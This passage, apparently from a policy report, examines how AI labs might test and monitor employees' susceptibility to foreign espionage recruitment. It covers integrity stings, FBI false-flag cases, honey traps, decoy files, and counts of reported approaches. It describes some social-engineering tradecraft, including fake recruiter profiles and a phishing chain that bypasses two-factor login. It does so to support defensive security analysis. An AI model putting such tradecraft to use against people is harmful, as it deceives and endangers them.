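The judgment concerns public officials, but a lab in a dispute with an employee could cite it to show that random tests can be legitimate. The employee's lawyer would reply that a judge had authorised Cavca's test beforehand, after reviewing evidence of corruption at the inspectorate, and that the lab had neither a judge's approval nor such evidence.

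### Seumas Miller's conditions

The philosopher Seumas Miller, who has written at length on police corruption, accepts this kind of test under conditions that come in substance to these:

- no other feasible method would expose the offence
- investigators reasonably suspect the person of committing it
- the person ordinarily meets the kind of opportunity that the test presents
- the inducement is one that an ordinary person could be expected to resist

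A targeted test of a traffic officer with a record of complaints can meet all four. Neither party to a bribe has a reason to report it, drivers offer officers money in the ordinary course of the job, and the sums are small.

A lab usually couldn't show grounds for suspicion, because it wants to test engineers about whom it knows nothing bad. It might cite the Strasbourg court's view that a proven risk to the group is enough, but a general warning that states recruit AI researchers is weaker evidence than the confirmed corruption among colleagues in Moldova.

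The lab would also struggle to show that it had no other method. A leg-up test or a two-person rule could be an alternative if the lab only needs to keep its weights safe, but not if it needs to know who would take a bribe.

A test must give staff an opportunity to take a bribe without improperly inducing them to take it, and these two conditions can conflict. A fake consulting call for $1,500 meets both. A state that wanted the model weights could offer millions, but a tester who offered that much would violate the condition on inducement.

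### Mystery shopping and criminal stings in finance

Financial regulators deceive staff too, but mostly to check the quality of their work. In mystery shopping, a tester poses as a customer and records what the employee says. In 2013 Britain's Financial Services Authority published the results of 231 such visits to six large firms that gave investment advice. In 11% of the visits the adviser gave unsuitable advice, and in another 15% the adviser had not gathered enough information to know whether the advice was suitable.

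The Australian integrity commission told the parliamentary inquiry that mystery shopping was a mild form of integrity testing. It is much easier to defend than a staged bribe because the adviser does her normal job, nobody tempts her to break the law, and the regulator can fault the firm without identifying her. A lab could use the same method to test whether its receptionists check visitors' identities or how its recruiters handle a doubtful applicant. The results would be useful for checking whether staff follow procedure, but would not show whether any of them would take a bribe.

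Criminal stings in business are much rarer, and the best-known American example, which the press called the Africa Sting, failed. In January 2010 the Justice Department announced charges against 22 people from companies that sold military and police equipment. FBI agents had posed as representatives of Gabon's defence minister and offered them shares of a $15 million contract. The sellers were to add a 20% "commission", half of it supposedly for the minister, who knew nothing about the plan.

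The first trial, of four defendants, ended in July 2011 when the jury could not agree on a verdict. In the second, the judge acquitted one defendant, and in January 2012 the jury acquitted two more and could not agree on the other three. The department dropped the remaining cases the next month, and later dropped those against three people who had already pleaded guilty.

Although the prosecutors had hours of recordings, defence lawyers argued that the agents had talked about commissions instead of bribes. They also attacked the credibility of the informant who had made the introductions, an arms salesman who had admitted paying bribes himself. A lab's tester would face a similar problem with language. Real recruiters use phrases like "consulting fee" because they are ambiguous, so an engineer who accepts such an offer can later say that she thought it was legitimate, and a tester who speaks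 plainly enough to rule that out no longer sounds like a recruiter.

Banks also use controls that need no deception. Since 1996 the US Federal Reserve has advised them to make staff in sensitive positions take at least two consecutive weeks away from work each year. A trader who hides losses usually has to keep altering records, and a colleague who takes over the desk may notice. Because everyone in these positions takes the leave, being sent away doesn't imply suspicion. Mandatory leave would help a lab against an insider who passes on information every week, but not against an engineer who copies a file once. For it to work, the lab would have to suspend the absent employee's account and have somebody else do his work.

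### Why police are a special case

Police officers can search people, arrest them and use force. An officer who takes a bribe abuses public power, and accepting unusual scrutiny is part of the job. The Australian committee relied on this when it recommended letting investigators use covert powers against police on weaker evidence than they would need against an ordinary citizen. An AI researcher has no such power, although the theft of the model weights she works on could do more harm than most corrupt officers do. That risk is a reason to guard the weights closely, but it does not by itself entitle her employer to hold her to a police officer's duties.

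Police also know that integrity tests come with the job. Recruits in New York hear about the tests at the academy and watch videos of officers failing them. Moldovan law requires employers to tell officials that they may be tested and to get their signatures. In 2016 the country's Supreme Court gave one man his job back because nobody had told him. A lab could easily notify its staff and get their signatures in the same way.

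An AI lab could not copy the legal protection that police integrity testers have. In New South Wales, the Police Act makes anything an officer does for an integrity test lawful. Australia's integrity commissioner told an inquiry that without such protection, even planting false information in a police database to see who leaked it would be illegal. A lab can plant false information in its own files, but a tester who offers an engineer a bribe has only the lab's written permission, which helps him under California's bribery statute but much less under Britain's.

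## Evidence from staged espionage approaches and honey traps

In a false-flag sting, government agents pose as a foreign intelligence service to see whether a suspect will spy for it. This is closer to real recruitment than a test with planted cash, because the target believes a foreign state wants secrets and must decide whether to supply them. The FBI has run such stings for decades, and court records describe some of them almost day by day.

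### Three people who agreed to spy

The scientist Stewart Nozette had designed defence and space technology for several US agencies. In 2006 NASA's inspector general began investigating him for false expense claims, which led investigators to suspect that he had also misused government information. According to the Department of Justice's *Noted Scientist Sentenced to 13-Year Prison Term for Attempted Espionage* (2012), an undercover FBI employee telephoned him on 3 September 2009 and claimed to work for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Nozette offered that same day to sell classified information for money and a passport to a country that would not extradite him.

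Over the next few weeks he collected $10,000 in cash from agreed drop-off sites and handed over secrets about satellites and early warning systems. At the last meeting, on 19 October, he pressed for larger payments and said, "I've sort of crossed the Rubicon." FBI agents arrested him soon afterwards. His 13-year sentence also covered the fraud and unpaid taxes.

Nozette's clearances had ended in 2006, so he was selling what he had learned at least three years earlier. A lab that tests only its current staff would miss former staff who could do the same.

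Nozette's lawyers did not dispute his guilt but blamed the FBI for the crime. FAS's *Nozette Was Manipulated by FBI, His Attorneys Say* (2012) quotes their claim that the undercover agent ignored Nozette's stated intention not to provide classified information and encouraged him to go further. Prosecutors called the allegations spurious. If the lawyers were right, the result reflected the agent's persistence as well as Nozette's willingness.

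**Mostafa Awwad**, a civilian engineer at a US Navy shipyard in Virginia, had already offered himself to Egypt when the FBI contacted him. Daugherty reported in *Prosecutors* that a prosecutor told the court Awwad had approached the Egyptian embassy first. According to the Department of Justice, an agent telephoned him in Arabic on 18 September 2014 and asked to meet the next day. Awwad agreed without asking for more information.

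According to the Department of Justice's *Navy Civilian Engineer Sentenced to 11 Years for Attempted Espionage*, Awwad then told the supposed Egyptian officer in a park that he meant to use his job to obtain military technology for Egypt. Three weeks later he brought four drawings of an aircraft carrier to a hotel, explained how he would get around the Navy's computer security, and asked for $1,500 to buy a pinhole camera. He later left a hard drive at a dead drop, a hiding place where spies exchange material without meeting, and took $3,000 from it. The agent gave him another $1,000 just before his arrest in December.

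Awwad also said he had turned down a better-paid job at Lockheed Martin because the Navy offered easier access to secrets. His lawyer warned that he exaggerated, noting that he had falsely claimed a top-secret clearance. People who want to impress a recruiter may exaggerate their access and loyalty, so a tester shouldn't take everything they say as fact.

The suspect in the most recent of these cases, Nathan Laatsch, was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, where his job was to help catch disloyal colleagues. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, the FBI learned in March 2025 that someone had emailed a friendly foreign government, objecting to the Trump administration's values and offering secrets. The Washington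 Post identified the country as Germany, according to ClearanceJobs.

The sender had attached photographs of his government identity cards with the name and face blacked out, but investigators identified him from details he had left visible. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that an undercover agent then answered him, and that cameras at the DIA filmed him folding handwritten notes into his socks. He left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park on 1 May. He asked for citizenship and said he did not need money. Agents arrested him at a second drop on 29 May. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and awaits sentencing in January 2027. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports the plea.

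### Why stings say little about a workforce

All three men failed, but the FBI had not chosen them at random. Awwad and Laatsch had volunteered before any agent spoke to them, so their stings tested whether they would carry out an offer they had already made. Nozette's case is closer to that of an employee approached by a stranger, but when the FBI called him, he had already pleaded guilty to fraud and tax evasion, was awaiting sentence, and owed the government a great deal of money.

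Suppose an agency employs 10,000 people, the FBI receives tips about three of them, and all three hand over secrets to an undercover agent. The failure rate among those tested is 100%, but the share of all staff who would do the same could be 0.03% or 3%, and there is no way to tell which from these three cases.

The public record also underrepresents suspects who reject a staged approach, because a refusal usually gives prosecutors nothing to charge or announce. One suspect who passed such a test is publicly known because the real spy was later found.

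In the 1990s, the FBI suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer, of being a Russian mole. CBS News reported that an agent came to his door posing as a Russian, told him that his "friends" were worried, and offered him a passport and a way out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning to a senior FBI official, who was leading the investigation of him.

He responded about as well as anyone could by promptly reporting the approach, but this did not clear him. According to the Washington Times (2011), agents questioned him for four hours in August 1999 and continued to press him and his family for two years, which sidelined his career. The mole was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent whom the bureau arrested in 2001. Investigators who believe that a suspect is an exceptionally skilled spy can read a prompt report as more evidence of skill. A lab that ran a simulated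 approach to test a suspected employee would need to decide and record beforehand how much passing would count in that person's favor.

### Fake profiles aimed at whole groups

Testing a group avoids the problem of studying only suspects. The best-known example comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, an alliance-affiliated research centre in Latvia. WIRED reported in February 2019 that the centre's researchers, with the armed forces' approval, had acted as a red team during a military exercise to see what they could learn about the participating soldiers and whether they could influence them.

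Over four weeks, the researchers set up Facebook pages and closed groups that appeared to belong to the exercise. They drew soldiers in with targeted advertisements, then used fake accounts to befriend them and ask about their units. For about $60, the researchers identified 150 soldiers, located several battalions and tracked troop movements. They also persuaded some soldiers to disobey orders, including by leaving their positions. Some of the information they found could have been used for blackmail, such as a married soldier's profile on a dating app.

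The experiment is good evidence that a cheap operation can gather a lot of information and sometimes change what people do. It does not provide a rate of susceptibility, because the centre did not publish how many soldiers it had tried to influence or how many disobeyed. The soldiers also thought they were talking to comrades and never had to decide whether to help a foreign power, so the experiment tested carelessness and trust more than loyalty.

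A US government agency agreed to a similar test in 2012. Two security specialists, Aamir Lakhani and Joseph Muniz, created social media profiles for a fictional young woman, Emily Williams, presenting her as a new employee at the agency. Within 15 hours she had about 60 Facebook friends and 55 LinkedIn contacts from the agency and its contractors. Men offered to help her get a work laptop and network access outside the usual channels. The testers then used a Christmas card posted on her profiles to get into the agency's systems. A fake male profile they tried at the same time made no useful contacts.

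The difference between the two profiles suggests that attraction played a part, although the test compared only one profile of each sex. As with the soldiers, nobody knowingly betrayed the agency. The men who offered laptops believed they were helping a colleague, and the agency was at fault for letting staff issue equipment as a favour. A lab could repeat that part of the test without flirtation by having an invented new employee ask for access.

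During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents into occupied Europe, employed Marie Christine Chilver to test whether trainees would reveal secrets to an attractive woman. She posed as a French journalist and approached them during practice missions in British cities. One Belgian trainee told her so much that SOE dropped him. According to files that Britain's National Archives released in 2014, she relied on conversation, despite rumours that she seduced the men.

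SOE had a better justification for such tests than an AI lab would. Its trainees had volunteered for secret work, they knew they were on an exercise, and a talkative agent in occupied France could get other people killed. The test also resembled the job, since the Gestapo would be listening for careless talk. But it measured how much a trainee revealed over dinner, not whether he would accept money from the enemy.

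### Honey traps and OpenAI's briefing

OpenAI warns its staff that spies may target them through sexual advances, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026). The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report from October, adds that the company's security briefings use a historical example from Russia, in which intelligence officers sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men to find out what would tempt each diplomat.

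This is a briefing, and neither report describes OpenAI staging such an approach. Employees can learn from a briefing what to report and that they would not be the first to report it, but a briefing produces no data on how they would behave if approached.

It can also teach them to suspect the wrong people. TechSpot quotes James Mulvenon, a consultant on Chinese business risks, as saying in 2025 that he was receiving an enormous number of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from "the same type of attractive young Chinese woman". Almost none of the women who fit that description are spies, and some of them work at AI labs. O'Neill's warning signs, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, apply to anyone.

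No company is publicly known to have staged a romance to test its employees' loyalty, and a lab's lawyers would have several reasons to forbid it. American employers can be liable for sexual harassment by outsiders if they know about it and fail to stop it, so a lab that paid someone to make sexual advances to an engineer would be in a very weak legal position. British employers must take steps to prevent such harassment. Any record of the test would also describe the employee's sex life, and European data protection law gives that kind of information special protection.

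Even the police have struggled to defend intimate deception. Kate Wilson, a British environmental activist, was in a relationship for more than a year with Mark Kennedy, not knowing he was an undercover police officer. In 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, found that the police had violated her human rights, including the right not to suffer degrading treatment. It later awarded her about £229,000. A lab would have less justification than the police, because it is not a public authority and would be deceiving its own employee to protect its property.

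Copying the Russian method, by sending one tester after another until one succeeds, would be worse still. It could reveal that an employee is gay or cheating on a spouse. The lab would then hold a secret that a foreign service could steal and use to blackmail the employee, who had been in no such danger before the test.

The lab would learn little about espionage from a staged honey trap. An engineer who goes to dinner with an attractive stranger has broken no rule, and many loyal employees would accept the invitation. To learn more, the tester would have to continue until the engineer trusted her enough to share secrets, and by then the harm would be serious. The lab couldn't rely on the target's own opinion either, because a man deceived by a skilled officer would also say that the woman was not a spy. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang told House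 committee leaders in December 2026 that he did not believe the woman with whom he had an affair was a spy, and he may be right.

### Decoys inside the lab

A decoy, also called a honeypot or honeytoken, is a fake file, password or system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A lab might put a large file with a convincing name next to its real model weights, or leave a realistic password in an engineer's notes. Opening the file or trying the password alerts the security team. The decoy stays on the lab's own systems and isn't aimed at anyone in particular, so it avoids most of the problems of using a fake recruiter, although the rules on monitoring staff still apply.

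In 2025 the payroll software company Rippling set a trap for an employee in Dublin whom it suspected of passing information to Deel, a competitor. Rippling sent Deel's senior figures a legal letter that mentioned a channel on Slack, its internal messaging system, which supposedly held embarrassing material about Deel. The channel was empty and staff had no reason to look for it. According to Rippling's lawsuit, the employee searched for it within hours. He later swore in an affidavit that Deel had paid him about €5,000 a month. Deel denied wrongdoing.

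The trap worked because Rippling gave the bait only to the people it suspected of receiving the secrets. The employee's search therefore pointed to a link with an outsider, which an ordinary decoy cannot reveal. A lab could adapt the method only if it already suspected a particular company or headhunter of recruiting its staff.

Experiments suggest that decoys can work even when people know about them. In a trial reported by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues in 2021, more than 130 professional red teamers attacked test networks. Only some of the networks contained decoy systems, and the researchers told only some of the attackers to expect deception. The effect on attackers was greatest when decoys were present and the attackers had been warned. A lab could therefore tell all its staff that decoys exist without making the decoys useless. Telling staff is also fairer and easier to justify under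 the European rules on notice. However, the participants were outsiders breaking into an unfamiliar network, and an engineer who has worked with the real files for years may recognise a fake.

False alarms make results from decoy files harder to interpret. Curious employees open files they don't need, and backup software and AI agents open them without anyone intending it. At Columbia University, Ben Salem and Stolfo planted decoy documents among volunteers' own files and found that the owners sometimes opened them by accident, more often when there were more decoys. A real insider may also never open a decoy, as when an engineer describes a training method to a friend from memory.

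A decoy detects one kind of misuse of access, after an employee has decided to look where she shouldn't. It does not measure her susceptibility to recruitment, because nobody offers her anything or asks her for anything. If no alarm sounds for a year, the staff may be loyal, or a recruited engineer may have taken only what she uses every day.

The same is true of software that monitors real files. Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in staff activity and document access, according to The Korea Daily, but it did not prevent Ding's thefts. Anthropic also requires several employees to authorise access to its core datasets, a control that does not depend on identifying a suspect.

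### Whether a government could test a willing lab

Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state threats, as saying that states target large technology companies the same way they target countries. If so, a lab might reasonably ask its government to test its staff. The FBI already has officers who know how foreign services work and can pose as their agents.

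In the United States, the main obstacle is justifying the test. The Attorney General's guidelines for domestic FBI operations let agents go undercover only as part of an investigation based on some information or allegation of a crime or a threat to national security. The tips about Awwad and Laatsch easily met that standard. A plan to test randomly chosen engineers would fail it, even if the lab's chief executive had requested the test. The FBI could perhaps investigate a foreign service's campaign against the lab and argue that a simulated approach would help the investigation, but that would be a weak basis for deceiving employees whom the service had never contacted. The CIA could not run the test instead, because federal law denies it internal security functions.

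In a proper investigation, the FBI has more freedom than a private tester. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect someone who wrongly trusts another person to keep a secret. Federal agents may also record their own conversations, whereas a private tester in California needs the engineer's consent. The FBI does not legally need the engineer's permission just to talk to her under a false name, but the lab's permission would matter for entering its offices and systems or using its real documents.

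Other limits apply to a government but not to a company. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection would apply directly if agents chose engineers by ancestry. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records about how citizens and permanent residents exercise their freedom of speech, unless the records are part of an authorised law enforcement activity. A fake recruiter who asked an engineer about her politics would produce such records. The FBI's involvement would also let a defendant plead entrapment.

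In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets a designated official authorise somebody to form a relationship with a person in order to obtain information covertly. The official must find this necessary for a purpose such as national security and proportionate to its aim. An authorised MI5 officer could then pose as a recruiter without the consent of the employee or the lab. A random test would be hard to justify as proportionate, since MI5 could instead brief the same staff or help the lab tighten its controls.

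A government tester has practical advantages. An engineer may report the fake spy to the FBI, and if the FBI is running the test, it can reassure her at once instead of opening a real inquiry. It would also know if a foreign service was already pursuing her.

But an employee who fails a government test could be prosecuted as well as fired. Nozette and Awwad went to prison for *attempted* espionage although no foreign state received anything from them, and an engineer who gave trade secrets to a fake Chinese officer could face a similar charge. The FBI would find it difficult to ignore what she had done, whatever it had promised the lab. An employee on a work visa could also lose the right to stay in the country. A lab that asks the government to run a training exercise should therefore settle in writing, before anyone approaches its staff, who will see the results and whether prosecutors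 may use them.

It is unclear whether the US government wants to do such work. The June 2026 memorandum that offered labs help with personnel vetting could lead to closer cooperation, but vetting people openly is a different power from deceiving them. In December, IANS relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration had disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft, even as foreign spies were targeting AI companies more aggressively.

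Legislators could provide the missing legal authority for these tests, as Moldova and New South Wales did for tests of their officials. A law for labs could limit simulated approaches to people who can copy model weights, require a judge's approval, and prohibit threats and romance. It would be harder to justify than a law covering officials, because engineers hold no public office.

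## Evidence from reports of real recruitment approaches

Foreign intelligence services approach employees, and employers can learn about these real recruiters from staff reports without deceiving anyone in a staged test. But the number of reports depends on how alert staff are and how willing they are to speak up, as well as on how many recruiters are active.

### Compulsory reporting by US contractors

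Companies that do classified work for the US government must report suspicious contacts under a federal rule known as the NISPOM. These include attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to get classified information without authority or to compromise an employee who holds a clearance, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting such an employee. The employee tells the company's security officer, who sends a suspicious contact report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that supervises these contractors. The company reports possible espionage to the FBI as well. Clearance holders must also report some foreign travel and close continuing relationships with foreign nationals, and they can lose their clearance if they don't.

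A DCSA official named Redding put the total at 30,000 suspicious contacts a year, which the agency narrows to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, according to Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. Some of the difference may be duplicates, but much of it is presumably contacts that were harmless or that nobody could assess. Contractors run roughly 13,000 cleared facilities, which file an average of a little over two reports each a year. DCSA can check only some facilities for contacts they failed to report. It carried out just over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office.

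In January 2026 the agency published figures showing that 28% of reported attempts to collect information came as résumés sent to cleared companies (DCSA, 2026). Another 21% exploited experts, for example through paid consultations, and 16% used business dealings such as partnerships and supply contracts. Email was used in 32% of the approaches, and 43% came from East Asia and the Pacific. Aeronautic systems and software were among the technologies most in demand. The agency described a significant shift from purely technical attacks towards approaches to people.

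These are shares of what contractors reported, and some methods are much easier to report than others. A personnel department can forward a résumé, but a friendship formed at a conference leaves nothing to forward. The regional figure also partly reflects whom staff find suspicious. If a security officer has told recruiters to watch for Chinese spies, an ordinary job application from Shanghai is more likely to be reported than one from Toronto.

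DCSA announced the findings alongside a campaign urging contractors' staff to file more reports. A successful campaign will raise next year's total even if foreign services are no more active.

### Approaches through professional networking sites

British figures on online approaches are larger and harder to compare. When MI5, the domestic security service, launched its "Think Before You Link" campaign in 2021, it said it knew of more than 10,000 cases in five years in which malicious profiles had approached UK nationals, a figure it considered conservative (Civil Service World, *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*). In October 2023 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, told the BBC that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in the UK online (The Independent, *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*).

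The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the problem doubled in two years. The first is for cases involving malicious profiles of any origin, and the second is for people whom Chinese spies had tried to reach. The period covered by the first figure is also uncertain, because University of Portsmouth (2022), announcing an app for the campaign, attributed the 10,000 to the previous year alone. MI5 had spent those two years asking people to come forward, which may have raised the second figure.

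The campaign gives staff four steps: recognise the profile, realise the threat, report it to a security manager and remove the contact. In its *Think before you link* pack, NPSA, the MI5 agency that now runs the campaign, advises employers to run their own version for twelve weeks, then evaluate their reporting statistics and check further with surveys or focus groups. An employer doing this would treat a rise in reports as a sign that staff had become more vigilant, but a government describing the threat could cite the same rise as evidence of more spying.

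Many professionals would not recognise an approach. In an April 2022 survey of 1,000 British users of LinkedIn or Facebook, also described by the university, 51% accepted link requests automatically and 45% thought individuals were rarely targeted. Button, Shepherd and Jung (2025), in *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, surveyed 2,000 professionals and judged a quarter of them ill-prepared because they didn't check requests or accepted risky ones.

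In an alert to Parliament in November 2025, MI5 said two LinkedIn profiles, under the names Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen, were fronts for espionage. A minister said that similar recruiters had also targeted economists, think tank consultants and officials, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

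On 3 June 2026 the domestic security and counterintelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin, their first of this kind, on Chinese spies' use of job sites to recruit insiders. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* described thousands of advertisements aimed at people with access to sensitive information. According to the agencies' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, Chinese military intelligence officers or their affiliates pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or personnel firms, advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts, and then press the successful candidates for information. Their cover companies claim to be based outside China, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026).

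Employees probably report job advertisements less often than direct messages, because an employee who answers an advertisement has made contact first. An engineer who reported one she had answered would have to tell her security manager that she had been looking for other work. Her employer would also have no record of the application if she applied from home.

### Two cases around AI companies

In late September 2026 the security firm Proofpoint described an espionage campaign against American AI policy experts by a China-aligned group it calls TA419. According to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the group impersonated prominent economists and AI figures. In February it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for feedback on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July it used the names of Lynne Parker, a former White House technology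 official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker in emails inviting experts to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls.

*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reported that the July emails did not ask for a password. When a target replied, the group sent a link that led through several websites to a fake sign-in page for Microsoft's file-sharing service. The page could capture the session that a successful login creates, so a second authentication step did not protect the account. Proofpoint did not identify any victims or say whether the group had got into any accounts.

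Suspected Chinese hackers posing as a former US official targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). None of those described worked at an AI lab, and the aim was to steal logins rather than recruit anyone. According to Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026), Proofpoint thought the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. Proofpoint linked the group to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied hacking. For a lab, the campaign is mainly evidence that a polite professional email can begin a hostile approach, and that a recipient has little to report until the second or third message.

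The other case involved physical surveillance. In November 2026, a US grand jury indicted Igor Andreevich D'iu, a Russian national, on charges of acting as an unregistered agent of Russia and stalking employees of a software company. The indictment does not name the company, but its description matches Palantir, whose products Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Prosecutors described a "state-sponsored operation to target and harass employees", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026).

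*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him employee profiles listing home addresses, relatives, careers, and "strengths and weaknesses". He allegedly photographed laptop screens at cafés near the office, carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, and posed as a food delivery driver to check who lived at certain addresses. He told investigators that he was working for "the Motherland", and he received three cash payments of $15,000.

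Martin does not report that D'iu or his handlers asked any employee for help. The profiles resemble groundwork for recruitment or coercion, but they would be just as useful for harassment.

The investigation began because one employee noticed him following her car and called 911. He followed her for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco, making illegal turns and running a red light as she tried to get away. Palantir's security footage then showed his car outside the office on earlier days and may have captured two other attempts to follow staff. If all three pursuits happened, it seems that only one was reported. Three events are too few to estimate a reporting rate, but the employees who opened the door to a delivery driver had even less reason to suspect anything.

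### Do frontier AI labs publish counts?

No frontier AI lab appears to publish the number of approaches its staff report. Anthropic's stock market filing warns about applicants with false identities but gives no figure. The statements that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Financial Times, as Constantin relays them, don't include one either. Unlike the contractors, labs without a government facility clearance have no duty to send reports to DCSA.

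Labs have good reason to keep their figures on reported recruitment approaches private. A foreign intelligence service that knows how many of a lab's staff it has approached could compare that number with the lab's count and learn how often its recruiters go unnoticed. A lab could avoid this by sharing the figures confidentially with a government agency, though the agency would still have to interpret them.

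### What a count can show

The expected number of genuine reports is a product of three quantities:

*reports = approaches × chance of noticing × chance of reporting what one notices*

The lab observes only the first number. Suppose two labs of the same size each receive 24 genuine reports in one year and 72 in the next.

| | Approaches | Staff notice | Staff report, if they notice | Reports | Approaches nobody reports |
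|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, first year | 40 | 80% | 75% | 24 | 16 |
| Lab B, first year | 400 | 30% | 20% | 24 | 376 |
| Lab A, second year | 120 | 80% | 75% | 72 | 48 |
| Lab B, second year | 400 | 45% | 40% | 72 | 328 |

In the first year, Lab B faces ten times as many approaches as Lab A, and its security team misses more than twenty times as many. In the second year, recruiters triple their efforts against Lab A. Their efforts against Lab B don't change, but a briefing campaign makes staff there more alert and more willing to report approaches. Both security managers see the same figures, even though the danger has grown at Lab A and the defences have improved at Lab B. The rise in reported bribe offers after Moldova began testing its officials could likewise have reflected more offers or better reporting.

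Counts of reported approaches also include false alarms, as the DCSA figures suggest. A lab that urges staff to report every odd message could double its count by receiving more reports about legitimate headhunters. If investors or regulators treated a high count as a sign of danger, a lab could improve its standing by making approaches harder to report.

The average also hides differences between kinds of approach. Suppose strangers send a lab's staff 100 dubious job offers a year, and staff notice 60% and report half of those. Recruiters also slowly befriend ten employees, and staff recognise one in ten of these approaches and report 30% of the ones they recognise. Five more employees receive threats against their relatives. All five notice, but each has only a 5% chance of reporting. The lab should expect 30 reports of job offers a year but only about one report every two years from the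 friendships and threats together, so anyone relying on its records would think that nearly all its trouble comes from job offers.

An employee who agrees to help a recruiter is even less likely to report the approach. The count therefore consists largely of failed approaches and provides little evidence of how susceptible staff are.

### Why coerced employees stay silent

A threat works only if the employee knows about it, so she will almost certainly notice it. She is unlikely to report it, because a report may endanger her relatives or amount to a confession. She may also fear losing her visa or expect to remain under suspicion, which is what happened to Brian Kelley after he reported an approach by someone the FBI had sent to pose as a Russian.

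The more a threat frightens someone, the more likely they probably are to both comply and stay silent. A lab can therefore learn little from a year without reports of coercion. If ten employees were under threat and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them did.

A lab's response to a report can expose the employee who made it. Suppose an engineer tells her lab that an official has visited her parents, and the lab removes her from her project the next day. Whoever is pressing her for files will soon find out that she has lost access and may guess why. The lab should agree with her, and with the FBI or the police if she involves them, on changes that don't give her away. It could, for instance, tighten access for her whole team, or monitor her account more closely while leaving her job title and projects as they are. Very few people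 should know the reason for the changes.

### Estimating how many approaches go unreported

A lab can estimate what share of recruitment approaches its staff notice and report by sending a known number of harmless contacts itself. A testing firm might email 50 employees from an invented consultancy, asking whether they would be open to hearing about consulting work. It would not offer money, ask for information or research anyone's private life. If ten employees reported the message, the reporting rate for such contacts would be about 20%. A lab with 24 reports of similar messages that were not tests could then estimate that it had received about 120 of them.

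The estimate is rough because the test used only 50 messages. The true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which puts the number of approaches between about 70 and 210. The estimate also applies only to approaches that resemble the test message. A lab cannot multiply its reports of threats by the same factor, and it cannot find a better factor by sending test threats, because those would not be harmless.

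Seeded contacts are still covert tests of staff, so the rules on notice, data protection and works councils apply. They are easier to justify than a full simulated approach because nobody can fail the test in a way that matters. The lab needs only the total number of reports, and the testing firm can tell all 50 recipients about it afterwards.

A second method uses approaches that someone outside the lab has already detected. Suppose the FBI has been watching a fake recruiter and knows that he wrote to 30 of the lab's employees. If six of those 30 are among the 24 employees who reported an approach, staff reported a fifth of the approaches known to the FBI. If they reported the same share of all approaches, the 24 reports again suggest a total of about 120. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

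This calculation assumes that approaches known to the FBI are no easier for staff to spot than the others. In practice, the FBI and staff are both likely to catch a clumsy recruiter who writes to dozens of people and miss a careful one who befriends a single engineer. The overlap between their lists will then be too large and the estimate too low. An agency may also refuse to name the employees who were approached for fear of exposing its sources, though it could compare the lists itself and give the lab only the totals.

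A lab can sometimes measure how often its staff report real email approaches without help from an agency. Proofpoint published technical traces of TA419's campaign, which other organisations can look for in their own systems. A lab that found the group's messages in its staff's work mailboxes could count how many recipients had reported them. A low figure would not be surprising, because employees reported few of the simulated emails in the Zurich group's first phishing study. The search would miss messages sent to private accounts.

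### Amnesty for late reports

Many employees realise what is happening only after they have done something they would rather hide. An engineer might take $1,500 for a phone call and recognise the danger only when the caller asks for an internal document. If the lab punishes undeclared consulting and late reporting, she has a reason to stay silent and hope the caller goes away, and a threat to expose her will be more effective.

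A lab could promise not to dismiss anyone for reporting a recruitment approach late, or for minor breaches such as an undeclared fee, provided the employee comes forward before the lab finds out. The promise would have to be permanent, because a recruiter can wait out a one-month amnesty. The promise should not cover handing over model weights or other serious secrets, and the lab cannot promise that prosecutors will be equally lenient. An employee who may have committed a crime needs her own lawyer before making a statement.

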